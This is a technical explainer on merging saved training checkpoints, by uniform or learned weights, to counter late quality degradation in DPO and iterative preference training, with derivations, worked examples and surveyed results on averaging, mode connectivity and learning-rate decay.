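# Merging training checkpoints to stabilise preference-based alignment: learned weights and uniform averages compared

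## Preference training, checkpoints and late degradation

Checkpoint merging combines several saved copies of a neural network into one by averaging their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alignment researchers use it to counter a problem with training language models on human preferences, which often improves a model for a while and then makes it worse.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. Training software typically saves one every few hundred steps, where each step is a small adjustment to the parameters computed from a batch of examples. The sequence of checkpoints from one training run is its trajectory. The model being trained is also called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

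The data consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. For a request to summarise a forum post, the preferred response might include the poster's question and the rejected one might omit it. The mark can come from a person, a reward model (a network trained to score responses) or another language model acting as judge.

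### From the SFT model to the DPO loss

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the classical pipeline. Developers sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. They then use reinforcement learning to train the model, now called the policy, to earn a higher reward. A penalty discourages the policy from departing from a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution is from the reference model's.

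Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, set out the derivation. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The standard model of preference data, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. A developer can therefore fit the policy to the pairs directly, by minimising the average of

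$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred response is under the policy than under the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between them, scaled by β, into a probability that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. With a small β, the policy must move further from the reference model to reduce the loss by the same amount.

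Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and β is 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Some steps later, the policy gives the preferred response −41 and the rejected one −49. Their log-probabilities have fallen by 1 and 11, so the log-ratios differ by 10. Multiplying by β gives 1, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(1) = 0.313$.

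The loss has more than halved, but the preferred response is now about 2.7 times less likely than before. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses usually fall during DPO. The probability they lose has to go to responses outside the pair.

### A round of iterative DPO

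A fixed set of pairs goes stale, because the changing policy soon writes responses unlike those in the data. Iterative DPO collects new pairs in rounds. A typical round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A person, reward model or judge marks a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt.
3. The developer trains the policy on the new pairs with the DPO loss, using the policy from the end of the last round as the reference model.
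4. The newly trained policy replaces the reference model, and the next round begins.

Some variants update the reference model gradually or keep it fixed. When the reference model is fully replaced each round, β limits only how far the policy moves within that round, so over many rounds the policy can end up far from the SFT model.

### Evidence that quality peaks and then falls

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on the training objective while the quality that the objective was meant to represent gets worse. Late degradation is a broader term for any fall in measured quality after an earlier peak in the same training process, whatever the cause.

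The earliest evidence of late degradation in DPO and related methods comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset to give a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to a stated alternative. As KL divergence from the reference model grew, win rates rose, peaked and fell under all three losses. Most of the loosely constrained runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The decline depended on both model size and loss. The smallest model degraded almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic curve with a squared distance from a fixed target gap.

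Newer models behave similarly. Barla and colleagues trained several models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the public preference dataset UltraFeedback, and compared each model with its own SFT starting point after every pass through the data. On every base model, DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped significantly. They used one random seed, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain, but the same pattern across several models is unlikely to be due to chance.

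The loss gives little warning of this. In the same experiments, the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not have the best win rate. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when comparing whole training runs of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The learning rate and β with the lowest validation loss scored, on average, 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst on chat benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, the best DPO setting gained 176 Elo points (a rating computed from pairwise wins) over the SFT model, but the worst finished 295 points behind the best, and so below the SFT model. These scores were measured at the end of training, so they do not by themselves show that a poor run was ever better.

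The gap in the loss can also be misleading. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) covers 16 DPO settings for models that operate software tools. It reports that one setting overfitted until its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01, and that another lost earlier skills in airline and retail tasks. The size of the gap was a worse guide to a good checkpoint than whether the preferred response had become more likely than it was under the reference model.

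Results from repeated rounds are more mixed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to put another network's internal activity into words, reports up to six rounds of DPO. Gains were large in the early rounds and small in the later ones, while repetition within the outputs kept growing, so the final checkpoint was chosen by validation performance. In image generation, *BideDPO* (2025) reports improvement through the third round and a slight decline in the fourth.

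By contrast, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, although some remained after four rounds. In each round, they retrained a reward model on new preferences and optimised the policy against it with reinforcement learning. Their labels came from a large reward model that also defined true quality, so each round brought reliable corrections. *BideDPO* relied on an automated scorer whose biases could recur in every round, which may account for much of the difference.

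### Four causes of late degradation

Four different processes can produce the same falling curve, and one run may suffer from several at once.

Random movement of the parameters is the most benign explanation for late degradation. Each step uses a small random batch, so its direction is partly random, and the useful part of the step shrinks as training goes on. A preference pair pulls on the gap Δ with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which in the worked example falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.027 at a gap of 10. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats training on a pair as effectively over once this pull drops below a tolerance that represents update noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run. With a tolerance of 0.02, training in the example would effectively stop at a gap of about 14. After that, noise can dominate the updates,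 and a checkpoint's quality depends partly on when it happened to be saved.

Mahadik and colleagues saw large swings between neighbouring checkpoints. For one Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, the ranking of nine settings at step 96 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but this rose to 0.72 by step 144. Some of the swings may come from the benchmarks and the judge rather than the parameters.

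A policy trained on a flawed objective drifts in a steady direction. Preference data capture what people want imperfectly, so a policy that keeps optimising for them eventually fits their errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate how far a policy can safely move to the amount of data. They prove that, with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, and the formula closely fitted their experiments with separate reward models. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so doubling the number of comparisons adds about 0.7 to it. A policy that moves beyond this budget risks over-optimising.

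DPO can also drift because many different policies can minimise its loss. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and two contradictory pairs, one preferring the first response to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two responses minimises the loss, but a policy that puts all its probability on the third response, which does not appear in the data, also minimises it.

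Mislabelled pairs pull the policy the wrong way, and the formula for the pull suggests why they can do more harm late in training. In the worked example with a gap of 10, swapping the labels raises the pull from 0.027 to 0.073, because the loss gives most weight to pairs that the policy ranks opposite to their labels. As the policy learns the correctly labelled pairs, the mislabelled ones make up a growing share of each update.

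Scattered errors may still be tolerable. Aouad and colleagues' law keeps its form when labels are noisy and mistakes are most likely between responses of similar quality; only the constant in the guaranteed gain changes. Systematic errors are more worrying because they add up to a flawed objective. *BideDPO* hypothesises that its fourth-round decline occurred because the model had begun to fit the quirks of its automatic scorer. One defence is to remove doubtful pairs before training. The tool-calling study discards a pair if the action labelled wrong was in fact correct, or if the preferred attempt had already gone wrong before the two attempts diverged.

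Errors can pass from one round to the next through the reference model only if that model is updated. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy preferences bias the policy in one round, the biased policy becomes the reference model for the next and passes its bias on. The loss then measures change from a model that already favours responses the last round wrongly made likely, so the pull towards that model helps to preserve the mistake. The experiments of Wolf and colleagues point the same way, although they concern the policy's starting point in each round of reinforcement learning. Restarting from the SFT model was robust, while policies trained from the other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

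Repeated rounds of preference training can go wrong even with perfect labels. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove this for IPO and derive parallel results for DPO. In their model, α is the current policy's share in the next reference model (α = 1 is full replacement), λ is the share of training responses that the current policy generates, and $s$ is the update strength. A larger $s$ means a weaker pull towards the reference model, so it has the opposite effect to a larger β in DPO.

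Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. A policy that gives each response a third of the probability is then a resting point, but an unstable one whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 s^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1.$$

Under full replacement, the condition holds for any positive $a$, $s$ and λ, and a policy that starts near the balance point keeps oscillating around it. When preferences instead form a consistent order, in a sufficiently strong sense, full replacement moves all the probability to the top response and the variety of outputs falls to zero. A fixed anchor, weaker updates and some data from outside the current policy all help, and the policy provably stabilises in a range of settings.

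Chen and colleagues tested the theory by iterating their formula on tables of four responses built from human ratings, without training language models. Only 118 tables were cyclic, while 4,924 had a strong consistent order, so on this evidence loss of variety is the more common danger. Whether this loss counts as degradation depends on the use, since the surviving response is the one people like best.

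### Merged models and their history

Let $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_K$ be the parameters of $K$ checkpoints with the same architecture. A merged model has the parameters

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\theta_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

The calculation runs separately for each parameter. If a parameter is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.13 in three checkpoints, a uniform average, which gives every checkpoint the same weight, is 0.13. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.139. Learned weights are coefficients that a developer fits by optimising an objective on data while keeping the checkpoints fixed. Either way, the result is one model that takes no more compute to run than a single checkpoint, whereas an ensemble runs every member and combines their predictions. Some merging methods drop the restrictions on the weights. Task arithmetic, for example, adds up the changes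 that fine-tuning made to a common base model, and can also subtract them. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compares it with other merging methods.

Averaging along a single training trajectory is older than averaging across separate runs. In *Model Merging*, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone trace it to Ruppert (1988) and Polyak and Juditsky (1992), who sped up stochastic optimisation by uniformly averaging successive parameter values. Deep-learning practitioners later averaged only the last stretch of a run, or kept an exponential moving average (EMA), in which older parameters count for less at each step. Stochastic weight averaging (Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) combines checkpoint averaging with deliberate exploration of a low-loss region. Model soups (Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) average models from separate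 fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained starting point. Iterative DPO yields a single trajectory as long as each round continues from the last. If every round restarts from the SFT model, the final policies are the ends of separate branches, and averaging them is closer to making a model soup.

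## Why averaging checkpoints can help

An average of checkpoints can beat the last checkpoint for two reasons that people often confuse. First, averaging cancels random scatter, which brings the merged model closer to the point that the checkpoints fluctuate around. This helps in almost any noisy run. Second, the average includes older checkpoints, so it moves the model back towards an earlier stage of training. This helps only if training has gone too far, and otherwise it gives up progress.

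### Cancelling random scatter

The effect is easiest to derive for a model with one parameter $x$ and the loss $L(x) = \tfrac12 d x^2$. The curvature $d$ measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum at zero. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, use this case to show why training at a constant learning rate never settles. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Each random batch gives the true slope $dx$ plus an error $\xi_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives

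$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta d)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t .$$

The first term shrinks the old error and the second adds a new one. If ηd lies between 0 and 2, the two eventually balance. Write $b = 1-\eta d$, and let $V$ be the variance of $x$ once they do. Another step must leave $V$ unchanged, so $V = b^2V + \eta^2\sigma^2$, which gives

$$V = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{d\,(2-\eta d)} .$$

A lower learning rate reduces this scatter, but more training at the same rate does not.

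If the errors of $k$ checkpoints are independent, their sum has variance $kV$. Averaging divides the sum by $k$, which divides its variance by $k^2$ and leaves $V/k$. The expected excess loss is $d/2$ times the variance, so it also falls by a factor of $k$.

Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent, because each step passes on a fraction $b$ of the previous error. Two checkpoints $s$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho = b^s$, and the variance of a uniform average becomes

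$$\frac{V}{k}\left[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{k}\right)\rho^{\,j}\right].$$

This is a special case of the covariance formula in *Robust, Accurate Stochastic Optimization for Variational Inference* (2020). With $\eta d = 0.01$ and five checkpoints, the spacing makes a large difference:

| Steps between checkpoints | Correlation between neighbours | Variance of the average, relative to one checkpoint |
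|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.20 |

Five checkpoints saved ten steps apart are barely better than one, while a gap of 500 steps gives almost the full fivefold reduction. The correlation takes about $1/(\eta d)$ steps to fall to 0.37, so directions with little curvature need wider spacing. A real network has many directions with very different curvatures, so no single spacing suits them all. *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2023) describes parameters that settle quickly into random movement in some directions while still drifting slowly towards the minimum in others.

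The same work describes the parameters, at a fixed learning rate, as travelling around an ellipsoid centred on the minimum. The midpoint between two distant points on the ellipsoid lies inside it. When ηd is small, $V$ is roughly proportional to η, so averaging two independent checkpoints removes about as much scatter as halving the learning rate. Sandler's team predicted that averaging just two widely separated points would improve accuracy, and confirmed this with an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

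The derivation assumes that the run has settled into random movement around a fixed centre. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) explicitly makes the same assumption and starts averaging only once the run no longer depends on its starting point. Preference training often lasts only a few passes through the data, so the policy may still be moving in a steady direction when training ends.

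Averaging also does not remove errors that all the checkpoints share. Hu and colleagues prove that, on a slightly asymmetric loss, training at a constant learning rate keeps the parameters fluctuating around a point other than the minimum. They also prove that a running average of the parameters fluctuates around the same point, but less widely. A flawed preference objective causes a similar but larger problem, because the average lands near the centre of the region that scores well on that objective, even if people would prefer a model from elsewhere.

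### Moving back along the trajectory

Suppose instead that there is no noise and the checkpoints lie on a straight line, $\theta_k = \theta_0 + t_k v$, where $v$ is the direction of travel and $t_k$ the distance covered. A weighted average is then

$$\sum_k w_k\theta_k = \theta_0 + \Big(\sum_k w_k t_k\Big)v .$$

If training moves the model's parameters along a straight line, an average of the checkpoints is another point on that line, between the first and last checkpoints. However the checkpoints are weighted, the average cannot beat the best point on that stretch of the path. Averaging then acts only as early stopping, the practice of ending a run before quality falls. The average can beat every saved checkpoint only if the best point fell between two saves.

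When checkpoints lie along a curved path, their average can perform better than any one of them. If they circle an optimum, for example, their average falls inside the circle and may be closer to the optimum. Averaging might therefore help with the oscillation that Chen and colleagues derived for cyclic preferences. However, their theory concerns the probabilities of responses, and averaging parameters does not exactly average probabilities.

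Most runs combine scatter with drift. Suppose independent checkpoints scatter with variance 1 around a centre that moves 0.1 per checkpoint. A uniform average of the last $k$ checkpoints then lags behind the current centre by $0.05(k-1)$. If the centre has just reached the optimum, the expected squared error is

$$\frac1k + \big(0.05(k-1)\big)^2 .$$

It is 1 for the last checkpoint alone, 0.24 for an average of five and 0.95 for an average of twenty. A long average loses nearly all the benefit of averaging because it includes too many checkpoints from before the model was good.

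If the centre has overshot the optimum by 0.5, the lag helps. The last checkpoint has an expected squared error of 1.25, and an average of the last ten has about 0.10. Stopping five checkpoints earlier would have reduced the error only to 1, so most of the gain comes from cancelling scatter. With less noise and more drift, most of the gain would come from the early-stopping effect. Comparing the average with the last checkpoint alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

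Neu and Rosasco (2018), in *Iterate averaging as regularization for stochastic gradient descent*, make the link between averaging and early stopping exact for linear least squares. They average the parameter values from training with geometrically decreasing weights, so the earliest values count most. When training starts from zero, the expected average converges, up to a constant factor, to the solution of ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. They interpret the average as early stopping at a random time. A KL penalty also keeps a policy near its starting point, so the result suggests that including early checkpoints in the average could have a similar effect in preference training, although the proof does not extend to language models.

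Even in the linear case, heavy weights on early values can increase the variance, because a few noisy points then make up most of the average. However, a developer can store one trajectory and try many different averages, whereas each new penalty strength needs another training run.

Moving a tuned model's parameters part of the way back towards the pretrained model can recover accuracy and calibration lost in tuning. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between the parameters of pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, which tuning had made overconfident. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a merge with 70% of its weight on the tuned model scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the tuned one. The merged model's calibration error, the typical gap between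 confidence and accuracy, was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the tuned model. Because the experiment used only two endpoints, it does not test whether averaging cancels scatter between successive checkpoints.

The merges also lost some of the behaviour that tuning had added. Toxicity rose as the merges moved towards the pretrained model, and instruction-following tended to weaken. In preference training, moving back towards the SFT model could likewise undo wanted changes along with unwanted ones.

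### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the true optimum is (2, 0), and a run saves three checkpoints. From one checkpoint to the next, the first coordinate increases steadily past 2, while the second goes up and down.

| Model | Position | Squared distance from the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Checkpoint 2 | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Checkpoint 3 | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Uniform average | (2, 0.33) | 0.11 |
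| Weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Weights 0, 0.4, 0.6, fitted to a flawed target at (3, 0) | (2.6, 0.2) | 0.40 |

The uniform average reduces the squared distance to the optimum by 1.89 compared with the last checkpoint. Undoing the overshoot accounts for 1 of this reduction, and partly cancelling the bounce accounts for the other 0.89. Weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 cancel the bounce completely and reach the optimum, so learned weights can improve on the uniform average if the data used to fit them indicate the correct optimum.

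Now suppose those data point to (3, 0), perhaps because they contain the same labelling errors that caused the overshoot. The closest merge with non-negative weights summing to one is (2.6, 0.2), which gives the first checkpoint zero weight. Its squared distance from the flawed target is 0.20, compared with 1.11 for the uniform average. But its squared distance from the true target is 0.40, more than three times that of the uniform average.

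The badly fitted merge is still better than every individual checkpoint, so a developer who compared it only with the best checkpoint would conclude that learning the weights had worked. The ban on negative weights limits the harm from the bad fit. Without it, weights of −0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would place the merge exactly at (3, 0), where the true squared distance is 1.

### Why parameters can be averaged at all

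A neural network is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good models can be useless. Take a tiny network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, that multiplies its input $x$ by both of them. It returns $x$ when $a=b=1$ and also when $a=b=-1$, but the average is $a=b=0$, which returns zero for every input. Averaging does much less damage when the settings are close together. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(1.2, 0.8)$ average to $(1.1, 0.9)$, and the network returns $0.99x$.

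Large networks have many such equivalent settings. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters without changing the output. Two networks trained from different random starting points may therefore compute similar functions with very different parameters.

Researchers test for this problem by evaluating models along the straight line between two sets of parameters. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier as

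$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1} E\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big[E(\theta_A)+E(\theta_B)\big],$$

where $E$ is the error rate. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

To find out when this connection forms, they trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies and finished training each on differently ordered data. When they made the copies at the very start, averaging the two trained copies' weights gave a model no better than random guessing for every network except the smallest. Making the copies later removed this loss of accuracy. ResNet-20, a small network, had to complete 3% of its training first, and the larger ResNet-50 had to complete 20%.

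Fine-tuning of language models usually starts well past that point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that fine-tuning tends to make small changes that keep models in the same low-loss region, or basin, as their shared pretrained checkpoint. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) finds that linear connections typically require either a shared early trajectory or a procedure that matches the hidden units of separate networks. Any two checkpoints from one preference-training run share all their training up to the earlier checkpoint, so they are good candidates for averaging.

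Models tuned with rewards can also pass this test. *Rewarded soups* (2023) interpolated between two language models trained to summarise, one rewarded for completeness and the other for faithfulness. The interpolated models still wrote coherent text, and their scores on general measures of text quality changed smoothly from one endpoint to the other.

Longer training can weaken the connection. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the loss barrier between fine-tuned experts grew with training time, although it stayed below 0.35 even after five times the optimal duration. The experts used LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of low-rank changes. This restriction, which is absent when training updates every parameter, probably helped keep the experts in one basin.

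The evidence on DPO itself is unclear. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA versions of Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with several losses. Two supervised runs with different random seeds had very different parameter changes, yet the loss at their midpoint was only 0.004 higher. But they report a sharp barrier between a DPO model and one trained with RIFT, a reward-weighted form of supervised training.

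Their figures for that barrier can be read more mildly. The loss rises from 3.82 to 7.06 along the path and reaches 8.64 at the DPO model, so neither intermediate value is worse than the DPO endpoint. Their measure also penalises DPO for writing out long reasoning, because it scores the probability of the bare answer straight after the question. The DPO model was their most accurate. These models also came from separate runs with different losses, so the result is weak evidence about checkpoints within one DPO run.

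### What averaging does to unstable benchmark scores

The most thorough measurements of checkpoint averaging come from outside preference training. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) tracked seven language models, from 150 million to 13 billion parameters, as they learned to predict text in Japanese, English and computer code. Across nine kinds of task, scores kept rising and falling until the end of training in all except translation, and larger models were not reliably steadier. The models' answers to individual questions switched repeatedly between right and wrong.

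Averaging between 2 and 20 successive checkpoints raised the 13-billion-parameter model's mean overall score over the last fifth of training from 0.477 to as much as 0.483, and reduced the standard deviation between checkpoints from 0.006 to 0.004. Some of the drop in variation is automatic, because two successive averages of 20 checkpoints have 19 in common. The higher mean is better evidence that averaging improved the models, although the gain is small.

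The same study shows that if the checkpoints are close together, the score of the merged model is approximately the mean of their separate scores. Any gain over that mean has to come from curvature. For the one-parameter quadratic loss, the relation is exact:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k L(x_i) = L(\bar x) + \frac d2\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k (x_i-\bar x)^2 ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the uniform average. The last term is the cost of the spread between checkpoints, which averaging removes. In the two-dimensional example, the mean squared distance of the checkpoints is 1.67, made up of 1.56 from spread and 0.11 that remains after averaging. In a bowl-shaped region, then, the average always does at least as well as its members do on average. It may still do worse than the best of them.

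Nishida's team did not study instruction-tuned or preference-trained models. Preference-trained checkpoints may fluctuate for other reasons, and averaging them would smooth short-term noise but not remove a steady decline.

### Averaging and learning-rate decay

Developers usually reduce scatter by lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run, a practice called decay or annealing. Decay shrinks the random steps during training, whereas averaging leaves the run unchanged and removes some of the scatter afterwards. If decay has already prevented most of the scatter, averaging has less left to remove.

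Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested this on seven tasks from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. The tasks include translation, speech recognition, image classification and medical scan reconstruction, but no preference training. They added either an EMA or a uniform average of the most recent checkpoints to a well-tuned optimiser, NadamW, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

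Averaged models reached the target validation scores in 78% of the steps that the ordinary models needed. The estimated compute time for the whole benchmark fell from 636 GPU-hours to 548 with the uniform average and 540 with the EMA. The best window covered about 1% of training, and much shorter or longer windows helped less. That fits the trade-off between scatter and lag, since a short window cancels little noise and a long one includes outdated checkpoints.

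The benefits were much smaller at the end of training. On a speech-recognition task, averaging helped substantially when the learning rate had decayed little or not at all, but when it had decayed to zero, the averaged and ordinary models performed almost equally well. Runs that used averaging instead of a decay schedule did worse on every task except medical scans, where results varied widely. Much of the speed-up therefore came from getting something like a decayed model earlier.

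Large-scale pretraining shows a similar pattern. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its language model, tracks merges of recent checkpoints over a run of 25 trillion tokens (units of text). Merging improved benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant, and the gain shrank once the rate began to decay. These figures slightly overstate the benefit, because the developers tried three window lengths at each point and reported the best. They still chose a merge covering 500 billion tokens of training as the final base model.

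Other pretraining work gives more support for training without decay. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merged checkpoints from a constant-rate run matched the performance of a decayed model throughout training. *WSM* (2025) derives merging weights that approximate different decay schedules. These findings may differ from those of Ajroldi's team because pretraining runs are much longer and AlgoPerf's baselines are tuned to meet demanding targets.

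Averaging can still help when the learning rate decays. In image-generation experiments by Hu, Chen and colleagues, an EMA improved the results of all five runs that ended with decay, and decay with an EMA beat a constant learning rate with an EMA in four of the five. Decay with an EMA gave the steadiest parameters but slowed further learning, and a method that kept taking large steps produced a better model.

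Evidence from fine-tuning is closer to preference training. *Training for the Model You Return* (Au and Block, 2026) examines how to change training when the developer plans to keep an average of the parameters instead of the final ones. Its method, PACE, repeatedly pulls the current parameters towards their exponential moving average (EMA). In supervised fine-tuning of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, PACE reached a lower validation loss than both a standard optimiser with its best decay schedule and an EMA of that optimiser's parameters. Decay and ordinary averaging therefore left room for improvement, but PACE achieved its gain by changing the training trajectory, which merging saved checkpoints cannot do.

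The learning-rate schedule should also affect which benefit merging brings to iterative DPO. If the rate decays within every round, the end-of-round checkpoints contain little scatter and differ mainly because the policy has moved between rounds. Averaging them would mostly move the policy back towards earlier rounds. Checkpoints saved within a round at a constant rate would contain more scatter for averaging to cancel.

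## Choosing what the merged model is used for

A developer who has merged several checkpoints can release the merged model, use it as the reference model for further training, or continue training from it. Releasing it doesn't affect the training run. Using it as the reference model changes the loss, and therefore the direction of later steps. Continuing training from it changes the parameters, and in iterative DPO it also changes the data, because the merged model generates the next round's responses.

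| Use | Effect on late degradation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Removes scatter and drift that have already happened | Disk space and evaluating candidate merges |
| Reference model | Changes how fast and how far the policy moves | A second model in memory, if training does not already hold one |
| Starting point | Takes back part of the drift before the next round | More rounds, and sometimes several runs per round |

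### Releasing the merged model

At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so ten take 160. A program can read them from disk one at a time and add them up on an ordinary processor, so most of the compute goes to evaluation. An EMA needs only one extra copy of the model, but the developer must choose its update rate before training and cannot try another afterwards.

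Merging the checkpoints only at release is too late to correct errors that training has already built on. If a policy starts making an error in round two and then generates the training responses for rounds three and four, every later checkpoint is likely to make the same error.

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) tested this directly on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, which they trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. They averaged the checkpoints from steps 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 of one run, then interpolated between the average and the SFT model. This was no better than interpolating from a single checkpoint. They suspect that checkpoints from one run are too alike to be worth averaging. Interpolation also already moves a model back towards its starting point, so averaging could only have helped by cancelling scatter, and a learning rate of one millionth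 probably produced little of it.

In the same experiments, though, the EMA of the policy scored as well as the policy or better at a given KL divergence when the SFT reference was fixed. But the scores came from the reward model used to train the policies, so neither result shows whether people would have preferred the averaged models.

### Moving the reference model in DPO

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the pull of a preference pair fell to 0.027 at a gap of 10. Copying the policy into the reference model at that point resets the pull to its initial 0.05, so the policy keeps moving away from the SFT model.

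Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that updating the reference model reduces over-optimisation, although it might be expected to increase it. The curvature of the DPO loss depends on the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,[1-\sigma(-\beta\Delta)]$, which is 0.25 at a gap of zero but only 0.018 at a gap of 40. They suggest that once the loss has flattened, the usual early fall in the probability of both responses is hard to reverse, and probability keeps shifting to responses outside the data. Updating the reference model restores the curvature. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability towards sequences outside the data, while DPO with an updated reference moved it away from them.

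Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), comes in two versions. A soft update mixes the policy into the reference model after every step,

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow a\,\theta + (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{ref}},$$

so the reference model is an EMA of the policy with update rate $a$. A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps and involves no averaging at all.

Gorbatovski's team first tuned both versions on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Soft weights of 0.5 to 0.6 worked best, and hard updates worked better as the interval grew from 64 to 512 steps. The team then used $a = 0.6$ and τ = 512 for three model sizes, and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with those of ordinary DPO on 500 prompts per task. The table gives the win and loss percentages against DPO, excluding ties.

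| Model and task | Soft update: wins / losses | Hard update: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, dialogue | 42.4 / 32.4 | 39.8 / 36.8 |
| 2.8B, summaries | 46.4 / 41.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| 6.9B, dialogue | 35.0 / 40.6 | 39.6 / 37.4 |
| 6.9B, summaries | 40.0 / 47.8 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| 12B, dialogue | 40.0 / 36.0 | 39.4 / 34.2 |
| 12B, summaries | 43.8 / 45.0 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

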